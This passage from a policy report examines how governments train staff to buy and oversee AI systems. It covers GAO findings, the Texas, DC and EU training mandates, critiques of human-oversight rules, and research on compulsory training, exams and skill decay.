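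Slow procedures cause similar trouble. VA leaders told GAO that a contract can take two years to award and that approval alone can take up to a year. Another FEMA team, which wanted AI to help draft disaster plans, could not meet its deadlines with a new contract, so it used an existing one whose terms did not let it require the vendor to test the system after the award. DITAP partly addresses this problem by teaching officers to use the flexibility in the purchasing rules. Dimaapi's instructors stressed that buyers may try an approach that no law or regulation forbids, but officers who follow that advice still need the approvals.

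### Lessons that nobody wrote down

GAO mainly criticized the four agencies for not systematically recording what they had learned. The VA retired a system that searched veterans' survey answers for signs of suicidal thoughts because it did not improve on existing tools enough to justify the cost. Officials kept no record of the lessons, although the department had several other AI purchases aimed at preventing suicide.

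FEMA staff found that the damage-assessment system had trouble telling types of dwelling apart. They also expected it to be less accurate in regions that looked different from its training images. They told the vendor but did not document either point, and FEMA then extended its use of the vendor for another 12 months. FEMA had retired the system by February 2026.

Officials at the four agencies explained that their policies did not require them to record lessons. A course would not change those policies, but all four agencies accepted GAO's recommendation to change them, and Homeland Security planned to do so by July 2026.

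The missing records also make courses worse. Buyers at every agency said they had to work out how to buy AI on their own. The next buyer would learn most from an account of what went wrong in the last purchase, including the damage system's trouble with different dwellings. Without such accounts, trainers have to rely on general principles.

### Buying a system that finds storm damage

Suppose a state emergency agency wants a system like FEMA's, which would examine aerial photographs after a hurricane and mark the damaged buildings. The agency would send help to those addresses first. A vendor claims 95 per cent accuracy. The figures in this example are invented.

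A trained buyer would ask what the 95 per cent refers to. If only 5 buildings in 100 are damaged, software that marks every building as intact is right 95 per cent of the time but finds nobody who needs help. The buyer should therefore ask what share of the damaged buildings the system finds. The vendor replies that in its test the system found 895 out of 1,000.

That answer is better, but it depends on which buildings were in the test. The next table shows what would happen if the system assessed houses well and mobile homes badly, and the agency's coastal county had many more mobile homes than the vendor's test.

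| | Damaged buildings in the vendor's test | Found | Damaged buildings in the county | Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Houses | 900 | 855 (95%) | 500 | 475 (95%) |
| Mobile homes | 100 | 40 (40%) | 500 | 200 (40%) |
| All | 1,000 | 895 (89.5%) | 1,000 | 675 (67.5%) |

The software is the same in both places, but in the county it misses about three times as many damaged buildings, most of them mobile homes. A course can teach a buyer to ask for results by type of building. To check those results, the agency needs photographs from its own region that the vendor has never seen, and inspectors' reports of the damage. It would need about 100 damaged mobile homes to measure the 40 per cent rate to within about 10 percentage points. If nobody kept the reports from the last storm, the buyer cannot check the vendor's results.

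The buyer's other questions have similar requirements.

| Question for the vendor | What the agency also needs |
|---|---|
| May we share the results with counties, charities and federal agencies? | A lawyer on the team before the award, while the agency can still bargain |
| What will we pay in a year with three hurricanes? | An estimate of how many photographs each storm produces |
| Will you tell us when you change the software? | A contract term that requires it, and staff to repeat the test |
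| Can we stop using it at any time? | An official with the authority to do so, and enough inspectors to manage without it |

Standard contract terms can settle some of these questions for every buyer, trained or not. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will 2026) describes the terms GSA introduced for large language models in October 2026. The government may run automated tests of the model for bias, truthfulness and safety, and may suspend its use at any time. The vendor has seven days to report a significant change that makes the model more biased, less safe or less accurate. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, these terms override any conflicting vendor terms. GSA planned to add them to its catalogue of ready-made contracts in November, which could help hurried buyers like the FEMA team that could not require testing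 under an existing contract.

The terms would not help the emergency agency, though, because they cover federal purchases of language models and products built around them, not state purchases or software that only analyses photographs. The agency would also have little use for a right to test, because it has nobody to run the tests.

Other federal rules are still changing. In October 2026 the Pentagon sent its acquisition leaders new guidance on buying AI, intended to carry out President Trump's directives on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" in AI (Harper, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, 2026). No federal acquisition rule yet covered how agencies may use AI to evaluate bids (Federal News Network, *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI*, 2026). A buyer who relies on AI to score bids faces the same automation bias as the doctors who read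 a chatbot's diagnosis.

The vendor in the example may also refuse to answer, perhaps by calling its test results confidential or offering to share them only after the agency signs. Training can teach a buyer to recognise this as a reason to walk away. The buyer's ability to walk away depends on whether another vendor offers a similar product, whether there is time to approach one before the hurricane season, and whether the agency's director will support the delay.

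## AI courses required of whole workforces in Texas, Washington DC and the European Union

Certificates such as DITAP cover only the staff who buy technology. Many more officials use AI tools or act on an AI system's output, and some governments have made rules for all of them. Texas and Washington DC require nearly all officials to take a course. The European Union requires employers to develop their staff's AI literacy, meaning the knowledge needed to use AI systems and judge their output, but lets them choose how. A stricter EU rule for people who oversee high-risk systems does not apply yet.

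### Who takes the Texas course and what it covers

The Texas course comes from House Bill 3512, which the state Senate passed in May 2025 by 31 votes to 0. According to the Texas Legislature's analysis, the bill responds to the risk that employees will use AI incorrectly. Preventing incorrect use, such as pasting a citizen's medical records into a public chatbot, is a narrower aim than oversight, because an official who accepts a wrong fraud flag may be using the system just as the employer intended.

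Each Texas state agency must identify employees who use a computer for at least a quarter of their duties. Those employees and all of the agency's elected or appointed officers must complete a certified AI course every year. Local government employees and officials must do the same if they meet that threshold and have access to their government's computer system. The rule includes part-time staff and does not exempt counties that have their own AI officer, according to County Progress, a magazine for Texas county officials.

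The threshold is based on how much people use a computer, not on whether they have any responsibility for AI. A payroll clerk whose office has no AI system must take the course every year, while an elected county commissioner who votes on whether to buy one but spends little time at a computer does not have to take it.

The Texas Department of Information Resources certifies the courses. To qualify, a course must focus on how AI may be used in an employee's duties and teach good practice in "deploying and operating" it. Neither requirement mentions questioning a vendor's claims or overruling a system, though a course provider could read "deploying" broadly enough to include both. The bill does not require a test.

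By early May 2026 the department had received 87 applications, certified 57 courses and rejected 21, according to GovTech's *DIR Advances Statewide Artificial Intelligence Governance Work*. But the law's criteria cover what a course teaches, and a provider does not have to show that anyone learned it. The department is keeping its criteria unchanged for a second year and has extended the first year's certificates to August 2027, so a provider can run the same course for two years without resubmitting it.

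The bill requires an AI course to be as long as the state's certified security courses, but these are short and vary in length. Microassist's *DIR-Certified AI Awareness Training* takes about an hour, and Breach Secure Now markets an AI course of about 11 minutes to Texas public employers.

Local governments must report completion to the department by 31 August each year. A local government that has to repay a state criminal justice grant for breaking the rule also cannot get another for two years. This penalty gives local governments a strong reason to have everybody finish a course, but no reason to choose a good one.

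### A ten-question test

The Texas Municipal League's risk pool, through which local governments jointly insure themselves, offers one of the certified courses. Its members include 95 per cent of Texas cities, according to its *2026 Q2 Risk Pool Report* (2026). Anyone required to take the training can watch a free 34-minute video on AI and computer security, or listen to the audio as a podcast. The pool's *AI/Cyber Security Training* describes the video's test as optional and self-administered. A written list of participants is enough for the employer's records. Members of the pool can instead use its online learning centre, where a test follows the same material.

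The AI test in TML Risk Pool's *2025/2026 Artificial Intelligence Training Program* has ten questions with four options each. The same document includes the answer key, and the form has spaces for an original score and a corrected score.

The slides for TML Risk Pool's *Artificial Intelligence Awareness Training* contain the answers to all ten questions in nearly the same words. According to one slide, AI "may be confident but inaccurate or outdated", and the correct answer to question 4 is that AI may produce confident but incorrect information. An employee who paid attention to the slides a few minutes earlier should answer every question correctly.

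In seven of the test's ten questions, the right answer is the most cautious one. For example, one question is about what to do when AI use starts to cause harm, and the alternatives to halting it are to continue, to rely on the AI to correct itself, or to enter confidential data. An employee who skipped the video, picked the cautious answer to those seven questions and guessed the other three at random would score about 8 out of 10 on average.

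### What a pass proves

A pass still shows that the employee can recognise some useful rules, such as using only AI tools the employer has approved and never using AI to give citizens a social score. Someone who drafts letters with a chatbot needs to know these rules, and a short course is a reasonable way to tell them.

It is weak evidence that the employee can oversee a system. The table compares four of the test's answers with what the benefits official would have to do about a fraud flag.

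| Correct answer in the test | What the official has to do |
|---|---|
| AI may give confident but incorrect information | Work out whether the flag on this particular claimant is wrong |
| Summarising documents is appropriate if a person reviews the result | Find what a summary of the claimant's file left out |
| Staff should halt AI use if it produces negative impacts | Notice that the flags are harming families, and persuade the office to stop using them |
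| The government organisation is accountable for decisions made with AI | Find out who can overrule the flag, and take the case to that person |

The third row is the most misleading. An employee can stop using a chatbot at any time, but an official who handles one stage of a benefits claim usually can't switch off the system that flagged it. The official may not learn of the harm, because the affected families will complain to another office or not at all.

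Knowing that AI makes mistakes is also different from catching one, as the Berlin students and the doctors in Pakistan found. A better test would use cases. The pool could give staff ten short claim files, each with a fraud flag. Four of the flags would be wrong, for reasons that a careful reader could find in the payslips. The score would be the number of correct decisions, so an employee who rejected every flag would get 4 out of 10, and one who accepted every flag would get 6. This test would take longer than 34 minutes and makes sense only for staff who handle such cases, so Texas would have to give up using the same course for everybody.

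### Washington DC

Washington DC's mayor, Muriel Bowser, announced a similar requirement on 12 February 2026. All city employees and contractors must take training in the responsible use of AI, whereas House Bill 3512 does not mention contractors. InnovateUS, which offers free online courses to public servants, provides the training. Staff work at their own pace and have 90 days to finish after being told to take it, according to the DC Office of the Chief Technology Officer's *DC Becomes First Major U.S. City to Require Responsible AI Training* (2026).

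Washington DC's training focuses on generative AI, which writes text or produces images on request. It covers what these tools can and cannot do in everyday work, and teaches staff that they remain responsible for decisions they make with AI support. The city says the training will clarify when human judgement and review are "beneficial", which is a weak word when an official's decision could lead to someone losing their home.

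The announcement sets a deadline but includes no test and no plan to measure results. Because the 90 days start when staff receive their notice, the city could have measured results cheaply with a staggered lottery like the one in Nepal and Bangladesh. Between the first and second rounds of notices, it could have asked staff in all the agencies to check the same AI-drafted letter to a resident, with three planted errors, and counted how many each group found.

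DC also has controls that do not depend on what staff remember from the course. Since 2024, agencies that want to use an AI tool have had to show how it fits six values, including safety and equity, accountability, and privacy. The city has approved a version of Microsoft's Copilot chatbot, set up so that its data stay within the city's systems and do not train Microsoft's models, and limits access to other tools. These controls protect residents' data but help less when an approved tool gives a wrong answer.

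### The European Union's move from ensuring to supporting

Article 4 of the EU AI Act has applied since February 2025 to every organisation that supplies or uses AI systems at work, including public authorities. It has never prescribed a course, though it is often described as a training requirement.

The European Union's *Article 4 AI literacy* (2024) reproduces the rule as lawmakers first adopted it, which required organisations to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff who work with AI. Since 27 July 2026, organisations have had to take measures "to support the development of AI literacy". Lawmakers also added that organisations need not guarantee any particular level of literacy in any individual.

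The change from "ensure" to "support" is smaller than it sounds, because the old version already required employers only to act "to their best extent", not to guarantee that every employee understood AI. Both versions also require employers to take account of what their staff already know, where they will use the system and whom it will affect. This is an advantage over the Texas rule. An employer that follows Article 4 sensibly would train a benefits caseworker and a press officer differently.

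But the new wording drops the phrase "sufficient level", which was useful because it refers to what staff can do. Suppose one ministry can show a regulator an attendance list, and another can show that its caseworkers catch seven out of ten errors planted in their normal work. Under the old wording, the second ministry had much better evidence, and a regulator could at least have asked the first how it knew its staff had reached that level. Under the new wording, an attendance list is good evidence that an employer supported its staff's development.

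In the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lawmakers explained that they had heard a strict duty would not suit every organisation and burdened small companies in particular. They also thought organisations should pursue AI literacy whether or not the law required it. That reasoning is hard to apply to a public authority, which has no competitors to lose business to if its staff misuse a system.

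According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to drop the AI literacy duty and have the Commission and national governments encourage AI literacy instead. The European Parliament insisted on keeping the duty, in a softer form.

According to *AI literacy* by the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's network regulator, employers can currently comply without standardised courses, outside certificates or an AI officer, and supervisors do not routinely check their measures in advance. But the regulator advises employers to keep records, because a lack of AI literacy could count as a breach of their duty of care, especially if somebody comes to harm. As with American harassment training, this gives employers a legal reason to document what they taught.

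The regulator's advice on content is more ambitious, though it isn't binding. The regulator recommends basic knowledge of AI for everyone, then the risks of the particular systems the organisation uses, and finally training for specific roles. It also suggests that employers check whether their measures achieved their aims. An employer that followed all of this advice would do more than Texas requires.

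### A stricter rule for people who oversee high-risk systems

Article 26 of the AI Act sets out who may oversee high-risk systems, including many that help decide on access to essential services such as benefits. It requires competence, authority and support as well as training, which comes much closer to the conditions that the benefits official needs. A caseworker who has taken an excellent course but needs a supervisor's permission to set aside a flag lacks that authority. The article's weakness is that it sets requirements for the overseer but no standard for results, such as a minimum share of errors to catch. Its requirement of "necessary support" is also vague, since this could mean a manageable caseload or a telephone number.

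Lawmakers postponed the rule from August 2026 to December 2027 because the technical standards and national authorities that organisations need were not ready. For systems built into products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028.

The wait may be much longer for systems that governments already use. The 2026 regulation exempts systems that were on the market before the new date, unless their design changes significantly. Public authorities lose that exemption on 2 August 2030 (see also the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The table applies these rules to a high-risk system that helps a benefits office decide on claims.

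| When the vendor first sold the system | When the oversight rule applies to the office |
|---|---|
| After 2 December 2027 | From the first day of use |
| Before that date, with a significant redesign later | From the redesign, or from 2 August 2030 if that is earlier |
| Before that date, with no significant redesign | From 2 August 2030 |

An office could avoid the rule for as long as possible by buying a system in 2027 and not changing its design, but it would miss any improvements that required a redesign.

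In February 2026, the Texas Department of Information Resources adopted minimum standards for agencies that buy, develop or use AI, with extra requirements for systems that need "heightened scrutiny". According to *TAC219 General Information*, a summary by the University of Texas at El Paso, people must be able to review a system's inputs and outputs and disable it if it produces harmful or inaccurate results, and higher-risk systems need more oversight. The department has also asked every state agency which of its applications use AI, whether any need heightened scrutiny and what the agency does to reduce the risks. The state will probably learn more about its ability to oversee AI from the answers than from the completion rate for the course.

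### Green's case against relying on human oversight

All these rules assume that a suitable person can catch a system's mistakes. Ben Green of the University of Michigan disputes this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examines 41 policies from around the world. Some forbid decisions made solely by a machine, some stress that officials may depart from its advice, and some require human involvement to be "meaningful".

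Green first objects that people cannot reliably do what these policies expect of them. They follow wrong advice and override correct advice, and their own biases affect which advice they accept. Research described earlier, including the Dutch experiments on selective adherence, supports much of this.

Green's second objection follows from the first. He argues that human oversight policies give a false sense of security and make flawed systems look legitimate. If officials and the public believe a person will catch the errors, they may accept a system they would otherwise have rejected. When it goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the caseworker who approved the output.

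Green proposes to put the burden on the institution instead. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision at all and show evidence that its planned human oversight works. The public could then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

There is still a good case for oversight rules. People catch some errors, even if they miss many, and practice with a system's failures seems to help them catch more. A claimant who has lost a payment also needs someone with the power to reverse the decision, even if that person is poor at spotting errors unprompted. Some rules apply to vendors as well as caseworkers. The AI Act requires companies to build a stop function into high-risk systems, which training cannot replace.

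Under Green's remedy, a small town would find it hard to run a trial of its caseworkers before buying software, and members of the public would have to judge the same accuracy claims that many purchasing officers fail to understand. Some useful systems would be adopted late or not at all.

Much of the disagreement depends on what would happen without the oversight rule. Suppose a system flags 10,000 benefit claims a year and 1,000 of the flags are wrong. Reviewers catch 330 of these, so 670 families wrongly lose their payments. Suppose also that the old method, in which caseworkers chose which claims to investigate, wrongly cut off 400 families a year.

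If the agency would have bought the system anyway, the reviewers clearly help, because they save 330 families. But if the agency bought it only because a person would review every flag, the rule has left 270 more families worse off than the old method would have. Green's warning applies to the second situation. An agency can find out which situation it is in only by testing its reviewers before it relies on them, and that part of Green's proposal would be worth adopting even for someone who rejects the rest.

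### Too few people to check

Trained overseers also need time, and some agencies say they no longer have enough staff. In October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, told a conference in Washington that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" after cutbacks. "We just don't have the resources anymore," he said (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). He expected AI tools to do the work and report back to staff.

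Rojas would give AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, as few permissions as possible. He would let them work without a person only where the agency had analysed its networks, isolated the sensitive parts and set up a good system for managing risk. He also called for regulation. Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, favoured keeping people in the loop. He compared handing over control to giving a child a gun, since the adult remains responsible for what happens.

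Rojas was giving his own opinion, not the department's policy, and he gave no figures. His remedy, limiting an AI's permissions, also suits his own field better than decisions about citizens. It helps when the danger is something the AI might do, such as deleting files or changing security settings. A fraud-flagging system may need permission only to read claims and write a score, but it can still harm a family because the office acts on that score.

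A course cannot solve the problem that Rojas described, because it does not give officials more time to check flags. Suppose that checking one of the 10,000 flags properly takes 30 minutes, because the official has to read payslips and sometimes telephone the claimant. Checking them all would take 5,000 hours a year, the work of between three and four officials who each spend 1,500 hours a year on cases. If cuts leave only one, that official has 9 minutes per flag, and the office is short of 3,500 hours. A one-hour yearly course also takes up the time needed for two proper checks.

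The office then has three main options, none of which involves training. It can let the official skim every flag, which satisfies a rule that a person must review each one but will probably catch few errors. It can have the official properly check 3,000 flags chosen at random. That would show fairly precisely how often the system is wrong, but the 7,000 other claimants would get no check, and about 700 of them would have a wrong flag. Or it can set the system to flag only the 3,000 most suspicious claims, so that the official can spend half an hour on each. The office would miss some fraud, and would have to admit that the number of claims it can fairly investigate depends on the size of its staff.

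## Compulsion, exams and refreshers: which features of a course matter

The Texas AI course is compulsory, is repeated every year and doesn't have to include an exam. The EU rule leaves all three choices to employers. The trials described so far don't show which choices are better, because most of them tested a whole course at once. Reviews that pool many studies can help by averaging the effects, usually in standard deviations (SD), and comparing one kind of course with another. The comparison is rough because no one chose at random which courses would be compulsory, and compulsory courses may also differ from voluntary ones in subject, length or staff.

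### Compulsory and voluntary courses

Bezrukova, Spell and colleagues (2016), in *A Meta-Analytical Integration of Over 40 Years of Research on Diversity Training*, pooled 260 studies of courses meant to reduce prejudice and help people from different backgrounds work together. On average, compulsory courses had an effect of 0.42 SD and voluntary ones 0.37 SD, a gap that chance could explain, though the two differed more on individual outcomes. The researchers had expected compulsory courses to do better, because compulsion signals that an organisation takes the subject seriously.

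| Effect of the course (SD) | Compulsory | Voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion of the course | 0.37 | 0.71 |
| Knowledge | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Attitudes | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Behaviour | 0.63 | 0.42 |

People liked compulsory courses less but seem to have behaved at least as well afterwards. Bezrukova and colleagues report statistically significant differences in opinions of the courses and in behaviour, but not in the other two outcomes. The figure for opinions of compulsory courses comes from only two studies with 152 people, and the plausible ranges for behaviour overlap (0.40 to 0.86 for compulsory courses, 0.35 to 0.48 for voluntary ones). "Behaviour" here includes what people said they did or intended to do, and people who have just finished a compulsory course know which answer their employer wants.

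Research on workplace training in general gives more support to voluntary attendance. Blume, Ford and colleagues (2010), in *Transfer of Training*, pooled 89 studies of whether people use what they learn, and noted that researchers had measured this inconsistently. QIC-WD's *Training Transfer*, a summary of several reviews, lists voluntary participation among the features that help, along with a supportive supervisor and the fear that a supervisor will react badly to poor performance after the course. So it may help to let people choose whether to attend and then hold them to using what they learned.

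The sociologists Frank Dobbin and Alexandra Kalev studied diversity training using data on more than 800 US firms. In a 2016 article in the *Harvard Business Review*, they reported that five years after firms began to require the training for managers, the share of managers who were Black women had fallen by 9 per cent on average, and the shares of white women, Black men and Hispanic people had not improved. Voluntary training was associated with increases of 9 to 13 per cent for several groups. Dobbin and Kalev argue that compulsory training did worse because managers respond to compulsion with anger and resistance.

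Bezrukova and colleagues left out studies of whole companies, so both findings could be right. A course can improve the answers trainees give without changing whom the company promotes. Firms also choose whether to require training, and one that does so after a lawsuit may differ in many ways from one that invites volunteers. Diversity is also a contested subject. A course on AI errors would probably provoke less anger, unless caseworkers felt it blamed them for a bad system.

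### People who would not have signed up

Part of the disagreement comes from who attends, because volunteers tend to be keener than the people a mandate adds.

Suppose an agency has 1,000 caseworkers and offers a voluntary course on checking fraud flags. The 200 who sign up each catch 10 more wrong flags a year. The agency then makes the course compulsory. The other 800 might each catch 3 more wrong flags a year, or they might resent the course, become careless and each catch 3 fewer.

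| | Caseworkers trained | Extra wrong flags caught per person trained | Extra wrong flags caught in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | 200 | 10 | 2,000 |
| Compulsory, the others gain a little | 1,000 | 4.4 | 4,400 |
| Compulsory, the others become careless | 1,000 | −0.4 | −400 |

The compulsory course in the second row prevents more than twice as many errors as the voluntary one, but a review that compares the average gain per trainee would rate the voluntary course more than twice as good. Whether compulsion is worthwhile depends on how much the 800 gain, and few studies look at such people separately. The Pakistani econometrics trial did, and officials who had asked for the other book still learned something.

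Voluntary courses can also fail because hardly anyone takes them. Gegenfurtner, Könings and colleagues (2016), in *Voluntary or mandatory training participation as a moderator*, describe a study in which few people used an optional training simulator, mostly because they had no time for it during working hours. A competition with published results barely increased its use.

Gegenfurtner and colleagues pooled 29 studies with 4,729 trainees to see how people's motives relate to using their training at work. The correlation between wanting to master the subject and using the training at work was 0.40 in voluntary courses and 0.18 in compulsory ones, where 0 means the two are unrelated and 1 means they match perfectly.

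This shows only that keenness was a weaker predictor of who used the training when it was compulsory, not that people used compulsory training less. Compulsion may have dampened the interest of keen trainees, or supervisors may have made sure that the others used the training too, which is the purpose of a mandate.

The subject of the course may also matter. De Jong, Jansen in de Wal and Cornelissen (2025), in *The Effects of Voluntary and Mandatory Training Participation*, surveyed 1,122 trainees right after their courses and heard from 728 of them six weeks later. People who had chosen to attend were more eager to apply the training, whatever the subject. But the effect of compulsion on trainees' actual use of the training differed between courses in hard skills, such as a specific procedure, and courses in soft skills, such as communication. De Jong and colleagues had expected compulsion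 to do more harm in soft-skill courses, because people often think they already have those skills and supervisors can't easily see whether they use them.

Compulsion can also be a matter of degree. Among 311 trainees from eight companies, those with more choice about taking part were more likely to use what they learned, according to *The interplay between the level of voluntary participation and supervisor support*. This doesn't show that choice was the cause, because keen employees may also have bosses who give them more choice. Still, an agency could require every purchasing officer to take some course on AI and let each one pick the cases to work on, which would cost little.

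### An exam with fewer ethics questions

An exam gives people a reason to study even if they never wanted the course. The best evidence that exams can change conduct comes from American finance.

Financial representatives in the US must pass exams, including the Series 66, before they can sell investment advice. The Series 66 covers technical material as well as rules and ethics, including the duty to put the client's interests first. Until the end of 2009, rules and ethics made up 80 per cent of the exam. Regulators then cut that share to 50 per cent in response to calls for more technical training. The new outline, which took effect on 1 January 2010, includes topics such as a company's debt-to-equity ratio (NASAA, *Uniform Combined State Law Examination (Series 66) Exam Specifications and Outline*, 2011).

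Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter (2020), in *Can ethics be taught?*, used the change to compare advisers who had passed the old version with those who had passed the new one. Their data covered nearly 1.2 million financial representatives and advisers from 2007 to 2017. They compared people who worked for the same employer in the same place and year, so a badly run firm or a difficult market could not explain the result.

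Advisers who had passed the older exam were one-fourth less likely to commit misconduct in any given year than comparable advisers who had passed the newer one. The pattern was similar for fraud and theft, which everybody knows are wrong. This suggests that the exam affected what advisers considered acceptable as well as which rules they knew.

The effect was largest among the least experienced advisers. Advisers with a record of misconduct before the exam responded little or not at all. *Can ethics be taught?*, an article by Walsh published by MIT's business school, reports the same for advisers at firms where misconduct was common. The results for the traffic police in Ghana hint at a similar pattern.

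Advisers who had passed the older exam were also more likely to leave an employer during a scandal, and some left before it broke. Sutherland (2020) explains in *Study finds ethics can be taught* that staff often notice early signs, such as aggressive sales practices. Leaving is a weak form of oversight because it protects the person who leaves more than the clients who stay, but it shows that these advisers acted on a concern at some personal sacrifice.

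One reason for caution is that the date people took the exam, rather than random assignment, decided which version they got. Those who passed before 2010 had been advisers for longer, and many started during a financial crisis, which may have made them more careful. The researchers adjusted for experience and concluded that changes in who took the exam did not explain the result. Their records also include only misconduct that someone reported or discovered.

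Both versions asked many ethics questions, so the study shows the effect of putting more emphasis on ethics, not the effect of having an exam. The extra technical questions may also have improved investment advice, which Sutherland says the researchers did not assess. An exam for officials who buy AI would involve a similar trade-off, because each question on how a language model works takes the place of one on whether a vendor's test is sound.

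### When people cheat on the exam

An adviser who fails the Series 66 cannot use it to qualify, so candidates have good reason to study. Many other professional tests are much less demanding. California used to require accountants to pass a separate online, open-book ethics exam, which they could attempt six times in a year, according to the California Board of Accountancy's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2023). The state dropped the exam in 2024. Its reasons, Zhou explains, were that the main accounting exam already tests ethics and that there was too little evidence for the separate one.

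High stakes also give people a reason to cheat, and a pass gained by cheating is even weaker evidence of learning than attendance. TXCPA's *The Vicious Cycle of Cheating in Accounting* (2026) reports that regulators have penalised major accounting firms, in one case by $100 million, for cheating on internal training tests, continuing education tests and ethics exams. Regulators censured and fined one firm four times between 2019 and 2024. In the first five months of 2024, the body that polices US brokers brought nearly two dozen cases over cheating on compulsory continuing education, according to InvestmentNews' *Cheating for CE credits is on the rise* (2024).

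Supervised exams reduce this problem but cost more than an online quiz. They also change who stays in the job. Money Management, an Australian trade publication, describes a paper that linked stricter ethics requirements for financial advisers to less fraud. One explanation in the paper is that weaker advisers left because they did not want to do the extra work. A government might welcome such departures among its AI buyers, but losing many would hurt an agency that already has too few.

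### How fast skills fade

Even people who studied hard forget what they do not use. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (Tatel and Ackerman, 2025) pooled 457 reports on skills that involve physical movement, such as medical procedures. Without use, people lost half of the accuracy they had gained in training after about 6.5 months, and half of the gain in speed after about 13 months.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how often a course would need repeating. The table assumes that the gain in accuracy fades at a steady rate until it is gone after 13 months, and that each refresher fully restores it.

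| Time between courses | Share of the gain left just before the next course | Average share over the whole period |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 77% | 88% |
| 6 months | 54% | 77% |
| 1 year | 8% | 54% |
| 3 years | 0% | 18% |

On these assumptions, staff who take the course every year would have about half of its benefit on average and almost none by the end of the year. The Pentagon's three-year cycle for military personnel would leave them with no benefit for almost two years out of three. Longer intervals make sense only if the course taught little in the first place or if people practise the skill at work.

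Judging a vendor's claim is not a physical skill, so officials may lose it at a different rate, though probably not much more slowly. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023), the dissertation behind the later paper, cites an earlier review in which people lost mental skills faster than physical ones. The lessons of phishing courses also faded within months. Tatel thinks the pooled figures may understate the loss, because many studies gave people several attempts at the final test, and they relearned the skill during those attempts.

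Knowledge of facts seems to last longer than changes in attitudes or behaviour. In the diversity studies, the effect on knowledge held steady or grew with time since the course, while the effect on attitudes shrank. The effect on behaviour probably shrank too, by about 0.015 SD a month. An employee could therefore pass a knowledge test a year after the course and still have lost much of the habit it was meant to teach. Bezrukova and colleagues suggest that knowledge lasts because news stories and events at work remind people of the facts. These results come from comparing different studies, only some of which tested people long after the course.

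### What refreshers restore

People relearn a skill faster than they first learned it, so a refresher can be much shorter than the original course. But faster relearning doesn't help someone who has to use the skill before the refresher. Tatel gives the example of someone performing resuscitation after years without practice, when the first chest compressions may decide whether the patient lives. Similarly, a caseworker might regain the skill after handling five wrong fraud flags, but the first few families would already have lost their payments.

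Not every refresher works. Tatel cites research in which simple exercises often failed to restore soldiers' skills, such as operating the gunner's position in a tank. In another study he cites, only 5 per cent of medical students passed a test of first aid and basic life support two years after qualifying in them.

Occasional practice between courses slows the loss of skill, at least for accuracy. Some of the evidence comes from studies that tested the same people several times, so each test also served as practice. Planting known errors in officials' caseloads may therefore help maintain the skill as well as measure it.

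The evidence for short quizzes as refreshers is weaker. In *A Meta-analytic Review of the Effectiveness of Spacing and Retrieval Practice*, spreading practice over time helped students learn mathematics. Testing them instead of having them restudy the material added only 0.18 standard deviations across seven studies, and the plausible range included zero. If that also holds for officials, an exam helps mainly because people prepare for it, and a yearly quiz that nobody prepares for will do little.

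### Length, practice and the way a course is taught

Longer courses do slightly better. The diversity courses ranged from 20 minutes to 320 hours, and each extra hour was associated with an increase of about 0.002 SD in the overall effect. At that rate, extending a one-hour course to 28 hours, the median in these studies, would add about 0.05 SD.

The content of those hours matters more. Courses that only raised awareness had an effect of 0.35 SD on behaviour, compared with 0.54 SD for courses that also taught skills. This fits the contrast between the New York and Chicago police courses. Combining several teaching methods, such as lectures, discussion and exercises, made no reliable difference to behaviour (0.51 SD, against 0.39 SD for a single method).

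Lacerenza and colleagues (2017), in *Leadership training design, delivery, and implementation*, pooled 335 samples from leadership courses. The courses worked better when their designers first found out what trainees lacked, and when trainees practised, received feedback, and attended several sessions spread over time. Teaching in person worked better than self-study. Most awareness courses have few of these features, and some, such as feedback from a trainer, would be expensive to provide for a whole workforce.

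Like diversity and leadership courses, ethics courses try to change how people treat others, so these results are a reasonable guide to designing them. But much of the evidence is about what people know or believe, not what they do. Of the 438 results that Bezrukova and colleagues sorted by type, 229 measured attitudes, 104 knowledge and 12 opinions of the course. Only 93 measured behaviour, and some of those relied on trainees' own reports. About three-quarters of the studies took place in educational settings.

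The averages may also be too high, because studies that find no effect are less likely to be published. When Bezrukova and colleagues adjusted for studies that might be missing, the overall effect fell from 0.38 to 0.20 SD.

The leadership review reports a larger effect on behaviour at work (0.82 SD) than on learning (0.73 SD). That would be surprising if people apply only part of what they learn, so the difference may partly reflect how researchers measured each outcome. The study of investment advisers is stronger on this point because its outcome was officially recorded misconduct.

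The largest difference in the diversity studies was between courses that formed part of a wider effort, for example alongside mentoring, and courses that stood alone. The effect on behaviour was 0.86 SD for the combined programmes and 0.42 SD for the stand-alone courses. Only 13 studies measured behaviour after combined programmes, and organisations that run them may already care more about the subject. A benefits office could do the equivalent by training caseworkers to check fraud flags in the same month that it cuts their caseloads and lets them set a flag aside without asking a supervisor.
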